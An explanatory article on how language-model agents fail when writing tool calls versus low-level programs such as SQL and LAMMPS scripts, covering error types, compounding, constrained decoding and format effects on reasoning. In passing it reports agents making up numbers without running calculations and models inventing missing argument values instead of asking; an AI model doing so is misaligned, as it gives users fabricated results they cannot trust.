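# Natural-language tool interfaces and low-level structured programs: how language-model agents fail with each, and what reliability gains are claimed

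## What does an agent write when it uses a tool?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software. The model writes text, the software carries out the action the text specifies, and the result goes back to the model, which writes again. The model can only write text by itself, so to look up an order, send an email or start a simulation, it has to produce text that some program can turn into an action. That text may be a program in a strict language such as SQL (the standard language for querying databases), a choice stated in everyday English, or something in between. Some researchers and developers hold that agents make fewer mistakes when they choose among named functions with plain-language descriptions than when they spell out every operation themselves. This matters in practice because a builder can change the form of the text without retraining the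 model.

### From text to action

A model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far; the software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The model writes tool calls the same way it writes conversation. vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.tool_parsers.harmony_tool_parser*, the documentation of a program that reads the output of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, shows the raw text of a weather lookup. The model writes a marker that opens a channel, then the name of the function, a marker for the format, the characters `{"location": "San Francisco"}`, and a marker that ends the call. The characters in braces are JSON, a notation that records data as pairs of names and values. A parser, an ordinary program with no language model in it, finds the markers and extracts the function's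 name and arguments.

A tool call written without the markers does not run. Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that the model DeepSeek-R1 typed tool calls into the body of its message in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and none of these calls ran.

In the loop that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the tool, because "the model never runs anything on its own," and sends back the whole conversation with the result added. The model then either requests another tool or writes its answer.

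A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to models, each tool has a unique name, a schema, and usually a description in ordinary words. The schema specifies, in machine-readable form, the names and types of the tool's arguments and constraints such as which ones are required. A structured call is a tool request in JSON that has to match such a schema.

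The model receives all of this as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the service inserts the tool definitions into the system message (the instructions that precede the user's words), where they use up context. Software can also check a finished call against the schema, or enforce the schema while the model is writing the call. Enforcement usually relies on constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema at each step. OpenAI offers such enforcement as "strict mode".

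### One question, five versions

Suppose a manager at a chain of shops asks an agent: "How many refunds over 100 euros were issued in Berlin last week?" The day is Saturday 5 December 2026, so last week ran from Monday 23 to Sunday 29 November. With direct access to the company's database, the agent could write an SQL query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM refunds r
JOIN orders o ON o.id = r.order_id
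JOIN shops s ON s.id = o.shop_id
WHERE s.city = 'Berlin'
  AND r.currency = 'EUR'
  AND r.amount_cents > 10000
  AND r.status = 'issued'
  AND r.issued_at >= '2026-11-23'
  AND r.issued_at <  '2026-11-30';
```

This is a low-level program, which is text in a strict language that spells out every operation. To write it, the model needs a lot of information about the database. The refunds table has no city column, so the query has to find the city through the order and the shop. Amounts are in cents, and the table holds both pending and issued refunds.

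Now suppose that someone at the company has already written and tested a function, `refund_count(city, min_amount, start, end)`, with a query much like this one inside it. The agent can use it through a JSON call:

```json
{"name": "refund_count",
 "arguments": {"city": "Berlin", "min_amount": 100,
               "start": "2026-11-23", "end": "2026-11-29"}}
```

It can also call the same function from a short Python script, a practice known as programmatic tool calling, which Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared with JSON calls:

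```python
n = refund_count(city="Berlin", min_amount=100,
                 start="2026-11-23", end="2026-11-29")
print(n)
```

A yes/no list needs no code at all. This one follows the layout that Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, proposed as a replacement for JSON:

```
Thinking: The manager wants a number of refunds.
Refund count – YES
Order lookup – NO
Talk to a human – NO
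Assessment finished.
```

A YES doesn't include arguments such as Berlin, the amount or the dates. Either another step has to supply them, or the tool has to be so narrow that it needs none.

Last, the agent can pass a free-text request to a data tool and leave everything else to it:

```
Count the refunds over 100 euros issued in Berlin last week.
```

### Who does the detailed work

The five versions differ in two ways that people often confuse. The first is the output format, which is whether the agent must write in strict syntax or may use ordinary words. The second is the level of abstraction, which is how much of the detailed work the model does and how much the function it calls does.

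| Version | Output format | Who works out tables, units and filters |
|---|---|---|
| SQL query | Strict syntax | The model |
| JSON call | Strict syntax | The function |
| Python script | Strict syntax | The function |
| Yes/no list | Ordinary words in a fixed layout | The function, once it has its arguments |
| Free-text request | Ordinary words | The data tool |

Like the SQL query, the JSON call must follow a strict syntax, and a missing brace breaks it, but the model no longer has to account for amounts being in cents. A high-level function like this takes a statement of what the caller wants and carries out the detailed operations in tested code. Much of OpenAI's advice to developers is to go further in this direction while keeping JSON, by removing arguments the application already has and merging functions that the model always calls one after the other. For example, `refund_count`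 could accept "last week" as a period so that the model wouldn't have to work out the dates.

A tool call written in JSON is not necessarily high-level, though. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes an example tool named `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query, both as text. An agent could put the whole ten-line refund query into the query argument. The call would be valid JSON and match the schema, but the check would establish only that the query is a string, so the agent could still make any mistake that a model can make in SQL.

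The free-text request can mislead in the opposite direction, by looking higher-level than it is. It is the highest level of all if the data tool runs something like `refund_count`. But the tool may well contain a second language model that reads the request and writes the SQL. The answer then still depends on a low-level program, which the first agent cannot see. The second model must still write correct SQL, but the arrangement may still help. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points when a second model put a first model's free text into the required format.

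### The claim and the case for strictness

The claim that natural-language tools are more reliable has three parts:

- Strict syntax causes errors. Johnson and colleagues argue that a model which has to obey a format while it works out what the user needs does the job worse than one that can answer in plain words.
- Low-level languages need more documentation than a model can hold in its context or find by searching.
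- Functions with descriptions in natural language avoid both problems.

The documentation problem is most obvious with a domain-specific language, a small formal language made for one field and usually rare in a model's training data. *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (2025) covers a similar case, writing specifications for programs in Move, a young language used for blockchain software. Models sometimes called functions that do not exist, and the paper suggests this may be because they had seen little Move and improvised from other languages. They still did well overall, so rarity is only a handicap. The refund query shows that a common language like SQL can have the same problem, because a model cannot learn from the SQL in its training data that this company stores amounts in cents.

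*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) offers some direct evidence that ready-made functions help. In its experiments, agents tried to repair broken Android builds using tools that ranged from a general command line to a specific `run_build` function, and they performed better as the tools became more specific. The paper's explanation is that models can often identify the commands a repair needs but make errors in "low-level command syntax and sequencing".

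This result is about abstraction, since the agents with `run_build` still made strict, API-like calls. Johnson and colleagues did roughly the reverse, comparing JSON with plain words for the same sets of tools, none of which took arguments. The combined claim therefore depends on two findings, and either could hold without the other.

An old argument also holds that strictness is a benefit. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) observed that high-level programming languages had been a real advance because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. Formal text has to satisfy a few simple rules, which exclude a lot of nonsense. For Dijkstra, the ease of ordinary language is the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He had human programmers in mind, but people who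 build agents make much the same case. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) point to ordinary software engineering, where explicit contracts between programs catch invalid requests predictably. Anthropic advises developers that if they find themselves searching a model's prose for a decision, "that decision should have been a tool call". The yes/no list depends on this kind of search.

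### Rejected calls and wrong calls

The disagreement is partly about which kind of mistake is more worrying. An interface error is output that a parser or schema check rejects, such as a JSON call without its closing brace, a `min_amount` given as "one hundred", or a query that SQL's grammar does not allow. A semantic error is output that passes the checks and runs but does the wrong thing. The manager asked for refunds over 100 euros, but if the model writes `amount_cents > 100`, the database will count every refund over one euro and return a valid integer. JSON calls can have semantic errors too. A model that takes "last week" to mean the past seven days will send valid dates for the wrong period. An argument named `min_amount` may well include refunds of exactly 100 euros, which the manager did not ask for, and only the tool's description can show whether it does.

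Sigdel and Baral put execution failures in a separate class, in which a valid call fails at run time, for example because a file does not exist. Like interface errors, these failures are usually easy to notice.

Correct syntax is weak evidence of correct meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when leading models translate English into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time, over 90% of the formulas are well formed, but many don't capture the intended property. Models do worse on both counts with TLA+, a harder and rarer language for describing how computer systems behave. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models and found that only 26.6% of the outputs passed the syntax check and 8.6% passed the model checker, a program that explores the states a specification permits. Structured calls can also be valid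 but wrong. In one of the 335 failures of screen-operating agents in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), an agent sent a valid action for filling in a CAPTCHA, but the action contained a placeholder instead of the answer.

A rejected call often does less harm than a wrong one that runs, because it changes nothing and produces an error message, which agents notice much more reliably than a bad result. Kraishan tested this by inserting faults into the tools of an existing benchmark, over 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated explicit errors as a problem 91.3% of the time, but did so only 58.8% of the time when a tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded. The comparison is indirect because the faults came from the tools and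 not from the agents' own bad calls, but a wrong value, such as an incorrect refund count, looks the same to the agent in either case.

Recovery barely differed between the two kinds of error. Trials ended in the same state as a clean run of the same task 59.2% of the time after a rejected argument and 60.4% of the time after a silently wrong value. Two clean runs agreed with each other only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value the agent only reads changes its report but not the environment. That is still a problem for the manager, who needs only the report.

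Fewer rejected calls need not mean fewer mistakes, because a valid call can still be unproductive. Sigdel and Baral gave a very small model (half a billion parameters) either prose documentation or schemas with the same content. With schemas, the average number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but valid but unproductive calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The model completed no task under any condition, so the pilot cannot show which interface works better.

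Rejecting a call helps only if the agent learns the reason. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) gives the example of a flight-booking tool whose schema can require a date in the form dd/mm/yyyy but cannot require one in the future. The tool's own code checks that the date is in the future, which turns a likely semantic error into a rejection. At the time, the Model Context Protocol did not require the software between tool and model to pass on the error message, and the coding assistant Cursor would typically send the same past date three times. With the message and the current date in its context, the model can correct the year and try again. The protocol now recommends passing such validation errors to the model, but leaves this optional for errors from malformed requests and calls to unknown tools.

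## Where do low-level programs written by a model go wrong?

When a model writes a low-level program, it has to get every operation right, and many of its mistakes leave a program that still runs. Input files for scientific simulations are a good place to see this, because several research groups have studied how models write them. Many of the examples below involve LAMMPS, a widely used program for molecular dynamics, which computes how atoms move by working out the forces on them over many tiny time steps. LAMMPS has its own domain-specific language. If a researcher wants to fire a block of the metal niobium at a larger block at 2 km/s, part of the input file might look like this:

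```
units       metal
lattice     bcc 3.3
region      box block 0 20 0 20 0 65
create_box  1 box
velocity    projectile set 0 0 -20 sum yes units box
```

The first line sets the units to ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and picoseconds, so 2 km/s is written as 20. The second line gives the spacing of the niobium crystal, which the researcher may well not have mentioned. The box is 65 spacings long because the target takes up 40, the projectile 20, and a 1.5-nanometre gap about 4.5.

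### Seven sources of error

Models make syntax errors, often because they mix in a language they have seen more of. In *TrustedCode* (2026), a model wrote programs in WhyML, a language for mathematically verified software, and misunderstood syntax caused roughly 30% of the problems. In a binary search, for instance, the model used Python's division sign. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* similarly found that some specifications contained the backticks that mark a block of code in Markdown, a notation for formatting text.

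Models sometimes invent names that look right but refer to nothing. Some of the LAMMPS scripts that Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) collected for *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* set the projectile moving with `velocity projectile add`. LAMMPS has no such form, but it is a natural guess, and the researchers found it once in a discussion forum. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, note that inventions are more likely with private code and proprietary functions, which a model has barely seen. A company's refunds database is one example.

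A wrong type is a value of the wrong kind. In an example from *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the model called a tool that checks whether a web domain is available and passed it the text `"True"` where the tool needed the logical value `True`.

Models can also put commands in the wrong order. In the niobium script, `create_box` has to follow the line that defines the box. GPT-5.4 routinely put `run_style`, a command that sets how LAMMPS advances the simulation, before the box existed.

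When a model leaves out a setting, the software applies a default, which may be wrong for the task. Without `units box` in the last line, LAMMPS would read the speed in crystal spacings per picosecond and make the projectile 3.3 times too fast. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) saw an agent omit the `virial` option from a heat-flow calculation that needs it, and the script ran anyway. Models also fill in placeholder values. Many of the scripts Holbrook and colleagues collected gave the crystal spacing as 1 ångström, whatever the metal.

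A value can be wrong even when it has the right type and is in the right place. For example, models frequently gave the projectile's speed as 2000, which is correct in metres per second but means 200 km/s in the script's units.

When the strategy is wrong, every command is valid but the plan computes something other than what was asked. For example, an agent asked to count refunds would miss the second refund on the same order if it counted orders with a refund. In another task from Park and colleagues, an agent had to measure how far lithium ions drift through a liquid. It turned on an option that subtracts the average motion of the ions themselves, when it should have subtracted the motion of the whole liquid.

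| Error source | Does a parser catch it? | Does execution catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed syntax | Yes | Yes |
| Invented name | Yes, if it has a list of valid names | Usually |
| Wrong type | Yes, if it knows the types | Usually |
| Wrong order | Usually not | Usually |
| Unstated default | No | Rarely |
| Wrong value | Only outside a declared range | Only if the value is extreme |
| Wrong strategy | No | Rarely |

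The size of an error can determine whether anyone notices it. Park and colleagues give the example of a user who requests a time step of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond only wastes computing time, a step of 3 corrupts the results without any sign of trouble, and a step of 10 crashes the simulation. They call these benign, silent and loud errors.

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for tool calls. A schema check can reject a tool that doesn't exist, an undeclared or missing argument, or a wrong type. But if the model fills in one tool's arguments as though it were calling another, and they happen to fit the schema, the call passes the check.

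### How small errors compound

If a model gets each of a program's *n* elements right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole program is right with probability *p*ⁿ. The call to `refund_count` has five elements, the function's name and four arguments. At 99% reliability per element, the call is right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵), and a program with 40 elements is right about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). For the program to be right as often as the call, the model would have to make about one mistake per 800 elements instead of one per 100.

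This is a strong reason to expect high-level functions to help. The help would come from abstraction, since the call has five elements whether the model writes it in JSON or another way.

The formula's assumption that mistakes are independent is only an approximation, though. Holbrook and colleagues found that a script with one kind of error typically had others too. When mistakes cluster like this, more programs are fully correct than the formula predicts, because the same number of mistakes falls on fewer programs. If all the mistakes fell in one program out of a hundred, 99% of programs would be correct however long they were.

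Two other effects make errors more likely than the number of elements alone suggests. The elements have to agree with each other. For example, the box, target, projectile and gap must all use the same units, so a program can fail even if the model can convert each length correctly in isolation. Earlier output also influences later output. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, describe how a model that has just made a tool call tends to make another, even when the user's next message doesn't need one.

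Reliability also varies a lot from one element to the next. In the lithium task, only 1 of the 100 scripts from the simplest version of Park and colleagues' agent passed, and the other 99 all misused the same option. An average *p* would describe that agent badly, because it needed help with one particular decision.

The chance of completing a workflow is the product of the chances of passing each stage, even when the stages aren't independent, as long as each chance is calculated given that the earlier stages succeeded. Park and colleagues measured these chances in a five-stage simulation, with 300 runs per version of their system. The basic version completed 29.7% of runs, an average of about 78% per stage. The version with every added component, including a panel of models that reviewed each step, completed 74.7%, or about 94% per stage. An average gain of about 16 percentage points per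 stage therefore more than doubled the completion rate.

Repair loops give the agent another chance at some of its errors. If a check catches a share *c* of the errors and the agent fixes a share *r* of those, the reliability of each element rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*cr*. For the 40-element program, catching and fixing half the errors raises the chance of success from 67% to 82%, and catching and fixing nine tenths raises it to 96%. But a parser catches almost no wrong values or wrong strategies, so repeating a loop that relies on one does little to fix them.

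The formula also assumes that repairs do no damage. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists four recurring failures in simulation files written by models, including corrections that disrupt working parts of the input. A repair can also miss the cause of an error. In *TrustedCode*, the model got WhyML's remainder operator wrong, switched to an incorrect division module, and repeated that mistake before it found a solution.

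### The LAMMPS experiment

Holbrook and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown of where such programs fail. They gave eight models, released between August 2024 and April 2026, three tasks written like the methods section of a paper. The easiest was to hold an aluminium crystal at room temperature and normal pressure. The second was to heat nickel steadily from 300 to 2,500 kelvin until it melted, and the hardest was the niobium impact. Each model wrote ten scripts per task, for a total of 240, and every script went through four stages:

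1. A normaliser removed comments, worked out the values of variables and expanded loops.
2. A parser checked the commands and their arguments against a grammar of the language.
3. LAMMPS ran the script for only ten steps. If the run failed, the pipeline swapped the script's model of the forces between atoms for a dummy with no forces and tried again.
4. A checklist compared the physical settings with the task. Experts did this by hand for the five older models, and software did it for the three newest.

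The numbers below show how many of the 80 scripts for each task survived each stage without any correction.

| Task | Normaliser | Parser | Ran as written | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at rest | 80 | 76 | 61 | 58 |
| Melting nickel | 75 | 69 | 26 | 23 |
| Niobium impact | 78 | 48 | 11 | 1 |

Of the 158 scripts that failed, the normaliser stopped 7, the parser 40, the trial run 95 and the checklist 16. Each script is counted only at its first failure, so one that the parser rejected may also have contained undetected wrong values.

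Many runs failed because of one command, `pair_style`, which selects the formula for the forces. LAMMPS has several closely related options for metals, and models often wrote `eam` where the task needed `eam/alloy`. The task descriptions never named the option, because experts treat the choice as background knowledge. The dummy forces got 39 of the 95 scripts running, and 23 of those had no other fault.

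Newer models write much better syntax. The parser accepted 74% of scripts from the models released before 2026 and 91% from the three released in 2026. The share that ran as written rose from 32% to 55%, and the share that was fully correct rose from 27% to 46%, though experts have not checked the last figure by hand.

The impact task shows the limits of this progress. The parser accepted 24 of the 30 scripts from the newest models, compared with 24 of 50 from the older ones. Nine of the newer scripts ran, but none was correct. Two of the older scripts ran, and one of them, from GPT-5, was correct. Scripts that ran but were wrong therefore rose from one in 50 to nine in 30. The test lasted only ten steps, so some of these would probably have crashed in a full-length run.

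Compounding alone can't explain why the impact task was so hard. At 99% reliability per element, a script would need over 400 independent elements for its chance of success to fall to one in 80, and these scripts probably contain far fewer. Holbrook and colleagues attribute the difficulty to keeping geometry, units and command order consistent at once, and found that models often handled each part correctly in isolation.

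The test was also harsh in some ways. The models had one attempt, without documentation or error messages. They were instructed not to assume any values beyond the description, but the tasks left out the crystal spacing, which may have encouraged them to use placeholders. The parser covers only some of LAMMPS's commands, so it may have rejected a few valid scripts.

Holbrook and colleagues then packaged the three automatic stages as a tool that an agent can call while writing a script. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each used the tool to write one script per task, and an expert judged five of the six scripts fully correct. Opus got the impact right with the tool, after failing in all ten attempts without it.

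This result is encouraging, but six scripts are very little data. If they were random draws, five successes would be compatible with any true success rate from about 36% to over 99%. It is also unclear whether the checking made the difference. The first drafts already passed the automatic stages with few errors, so the agents did little repair. The tool also came with a guide to common mistakes, the agents used roughly ten times as many tokens as the models in the main test, and Sonnet 4.6 had not taken part in that test. The one failure, Sonnet's impact script, passed every automatic check even though an extra factor of the crystal spacing made the box 3.3 times too large in every direction.

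### What structured calls get wrong

A structured call has far fewer elements, and a schema can rule out some of the errors. Kokane and colleagues sorted the mistakes that models made on 150 tool-use queries into seven types:

- too few calls to complete the task
- repeated calls
- invented function names
- invented argument names
- wrong argument types
- wrong argument values
- invalid format

Most of these failures have a counterpart in low-level programs. For example, one model passed a wrong value, setting the category to "workplace" when it had to find jokes about food. Models also skipped optional arguments such as sorting and accepted the defaults. In 2024, the best model already had little trouble with format. On a scale where 1 means no errors, GPT-4 scored 1.00 for format, 0.94 for argument values and 0.84 for making enough calls. Weaker models did worse on format, with Mistral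 7B scoring 0.23.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that the leading models are now fairly good at selecting a function for a single request, but do much worse over several turns or when they have to decide whether to call a tool at all. One reviewed study found that when a user leaves out required information, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking. A schema that marks the argument as required will accept that value. The review also cites a result that models in a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls more often than models prompted in free text, an average of about 77.5 times versus 21.

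*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) gives the clearest count of argument errors. It describes a system that generates test scenarios for agents. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the specifications of seven sets of tools and wrote realistic tasks with the calls needed to complete them. A second model graded 391 records of this work. It rated the choice of tools perfect in 77% of them, but the arguments in only 42%.

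| Problem with the arguments | Records |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | 223 |
| Irrelevant argument | 44 |
| Wrong format | 35 |
| Wrong type | 31 |
| Missing argument | 16 |
| Wrong name | 11 |

The counts add up to more than the roughly 227 flawed records, so some records must appear more than once, but the order is clear. A grader from another company also found that wrong values were the main problem, by a factor of four to five. Only 3 of 893 calls used invented tools, and all three were real commands in the version-control program Git, such as `fetch`, that the tool set did not include.

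These figures probably understate format errors. The system forced the model's output to follow a schema, allowed up to three retries when validation failed, and discarded records that still failed, so the worst format errors never reached the grader. Language models also wrote and graded the calls, and no tool was run. The safest conclusion is that once software enforces the format, most remaining errors are wrong values.

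Agents often fail to recover from such errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong value that still fitted the schema. Of 516 runs that had been correct without the change, 286 (55%) became wrong. In 157 of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

### Is syntax still the main problem?

In ordinary tool calls, models usually get values wrong more often than syntax. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested 18 open models on 750 function-calling tasks each, and 14 of them made more wrong-value errors than syntax errors. The most accurate model got the value wrong in 4.1% of tasks and the syntax wrong in 1.1%. The exceptions included a one-billion-parameter model, which made syntax errors in 52% of tasks, and a 20-billion-parameter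 coding model, which made them in 32%. The tasks were simple and the function definitions clean, so error rates may be higher in real systems.

Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from messier conversations. None of the 57 models they tested completed more than 15% of sessions without a mistake. Among the models whose errors they categorize, wrong argument types made up 1% to 3.5% of errors, and wrong values made up 6.5% to 15%. Choosing the wrong tool and making redundant calls were usually more common than either.

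Low-level programs show the same shift when the agent has a good checker. The agents in Park and colleagues' tests could use LAMMPS's own syntax check, and every script they submitted was syntactically correct. In the simplest setup, 99% of the lithium scripts still failed. When one agent ran the whole five-stage simulation, 17 of 30 runs passed, one failed loudly and 12 failed silently.

*MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 169 molecular-dynamics problems and let them run the simulators and read the error messages. The best agent solved 21% of the easy problems and under 10% of the harder ones. Human experts got 87 of 95 quantities right in a validation study. The researchers explain that a simulation with the wrong forces or time step usually runs to completion, so the agent has no error message to act on. Some agents also gave up early or made up numbers without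 running the calculation, and better syntax would not fix those failures.

However, good evidence shows that syntax matters in some settings, most clearly in rare languages such as TLA+. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that the largest models frequently make simple mistakes even in common languages. That study examined only programs that had failed to compile or crashed, 86,726 in total, so it describes the failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

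Unfamiliar tools can also bring interface errors back. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 repeatedly used the wrong format for tools it had not seen before, while other models almost never did. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) altered the schemas of familiar tools, for example by merging them, and scored each attempt twice. Strict scoring rejected invalid calls, while lenient scoring carried out the original action each call corresponded to. With fully merged tools, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate was 69 percentage points higher under lenient scoring, because the model often chose the right action but could not express it in the new form.

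How much a natural-language interface could help depends on this mix of errors. In the LAMMPS experiment, 49 scripts from the three newest models failed. Eight failed at the normaliser or parser, 32 in the trial run and nine on the checklist. Removing strict syntax would have helped mainly with the first eight, and perhaps with a few trial-run failures that the parser's grammar didn't cover. Most of the other 41 needed a better choice of forces, units, geometry or order. The model would have to make those choices in any format, unless a function made them for it.

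## Does obeying a strict format make a model reason worse?

A strict format could also lead to wrong values and wrong strategies if obeying it makes the model reason worse. Using natural language instead would then prevent some of these errors as well as those a parser can catch. Researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose when they must answer in a strict format, mostly on mathematics and logic problems. Their results range from no loss to the loss of most correct answers.

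### How a format could cost accuracy

A model does much of its reasoning by writing it down, and the steps it has already written can help it reach the answer. If the format puts the answer first, that help comes too late. This reply to a question about overtime pay commits the model to a number before it has done any of the sums:

```json
{"answer": 460,
 "reasoning": "40 hours at $10 is $400, 5 hours at $12 is $60"}
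```

A schema with no reasoning field has the same effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 17% of a set of hard mathematics problems when asked for only an answer in JSON, and 59% when the JSON had a reasoning field before the answer.

A format can also make the model hit its token limit before it reaches the answer. Developers usually limit the length of a reply, and field names, punctuation and any other required text count towards that limit.

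Even with plenty of space, the model has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and field order while it works on the problem. Fan calls this capacity competition. Fan could not look inside the commercial models in the experiment, so the evidence for competition is the loss that remains after ruling out other causes. Kokane and colleagues suggest more simply that JSON's extra spaces and colons leave a smaller share of the tokens for the task. But shorter notations don't seem to help. *Notation Matters* (2026) replaced JSON with compact notations throughout an agent's work, including its tool calls, and all five model setups lost at least four percentage points of accuracy with one of these notations. A model's familiarity with a format may well matter more than the format's length.

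### How constrained decoding changes answers

Constrained decoding can push a model towards an answer it would not otherwise have preferred. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again. If *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for the next token *x*, the new probability is

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *A* if the schema allows *x*, and *q*(*x*) = 0 if it does not,

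where *A* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose `refund_count` takes a period instead of dates, and its schema allows only `past_7_days` and `previous_week`. The manager asked about last week, so `previous_week` is correct. The model would rather write `last_week`, which the schema forbids:

| First token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `last` | 70% | 0% |
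| `past` | 20% | 67% |
| `previous` | 10% | 33% |

Once the model has written `past`, the schema allows it to continue only with `_7_days`, so every call will be valid but two out of three will be wrong.

The mask checks whether a token can begin a valid value, but doesn't account for how likely the model was to finish that value. Suppose the model would usually follow `past` with `_week`, and with `_7_days` only 10% of the time, but would follow `previous` with `_week` 90% of the time. Without the mask, it would produce `past_7_days` in 2% of attempts (0.2 × 0.1) and `previous_week` in 9% (0.1 × 0.9). Someone who discarded the invalid attempts would get the right period 82% of the time, compared with 33% under the mask.

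In a more extreme example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model has no preference among 17 valid strings of zeros and ones, but masking gives one of them a probability of 1/2. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that avoiding this distortion would require weighting each token by the chance that the model goes on to complete a valid output, which is impractical to compute exactly. Özgü and colleagues trained a small add-on to estimate that chance, which cut the distortion to between a fifth and a quarter of its size under masking and made generation at most 25% slower. They did not measure the number of correct answers, so the practical benefit is unclear. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place, which lets the model adapt to it.

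### The 2024 study and its critics

Much of the later research responds to Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five models of the time on three reasoning tasks: school mathematics, joining the last letters of a list of words, and keeping track of shuffled objects. They also used four classification tasks, in which the model picks from a set of possible answers. The models answered in four ways:

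- in free text
- in free text that the model then converted to a format
- in a format that the prompt asked for, such as JSON
- in JSON mode, a setting that makes the model produce valid JSON

The researchers used nine combinations of wording to reduce the influence of any one prompt. They had a second language model extract the final answers so that small formatting errors wouldn't count as wrong answers.

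Stricter formats generally led to lower scores on the reasoning tasks. In school mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76% in free text and 49% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. Syntax errors probably explain some of Claude 3 Haiku's drop, because 60% of its JSON on that task did not parse. They can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop, since almost all of its JSON parsed. In the letter task, every reply GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning.

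On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases when it used JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal. The free-text prompt described the layout of the answer, but one of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. Kurt, whose company specialises in structured output, reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with improved prompts. Structured output scored higher by one point in mathematics, four in the letter task and three in the shuffled-objects task. These margins are small (four points on the letter task is six of its 150 questions), so they are better evidence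 against a large loss than for a gain.

Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found another flaw. Google's software sorted schema fields alphabetically, so "answer" came before "reasoning". Castillo renamed the answer field "solution" and improved the prompts. Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 93% in mathematics under constrained decoding and 94% in free text. In the original study, it had scored 48% under constrained decoding. On the shuffled objects task, the model still scored lower under constrained decoding (86%) than in free text (97%).

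### Separating the format from the instructions

Fan's experiment takes up the objection about unequal prompts. Four models each solved 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, under four conditions:

- a short instruction to think step by step
- a 1,774-character JSON template, with fields for the known values, the strategy, likely pitfalls, a check of each step and more
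- an equivalent template in XML, which labels pieces of text with tags
- a prose prompt that asked for the same content in labelled sections, without any strict syntax

| Model | Step by step | Matched prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

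The prose condition shows how much of the loss comes from long instructions. They lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28. For GPT-4o-mini, the drops were about 9 and 19 points. On easy school mathematics, no format significantly changed any model's score.

Most of Haiku's loss came from truncation. Of its 100 JSON replies, 49 reached the 2,048-token limit, and 45 of those had a wrong result. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, only 2% of replies reached it and accuracy rose to 84.0%, recovering 31.5 of the 36.2 lost points. That is slightly better than Haiku's score in the matched prose, though Fan gives the prose score only for the standard limit. There is little sign that JSON syntax itself lowered Haiku's accuracy much. Haiku was vulnerable to truncation because it writes at length. On the problems that both Claude models solved, it typically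 used 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet.

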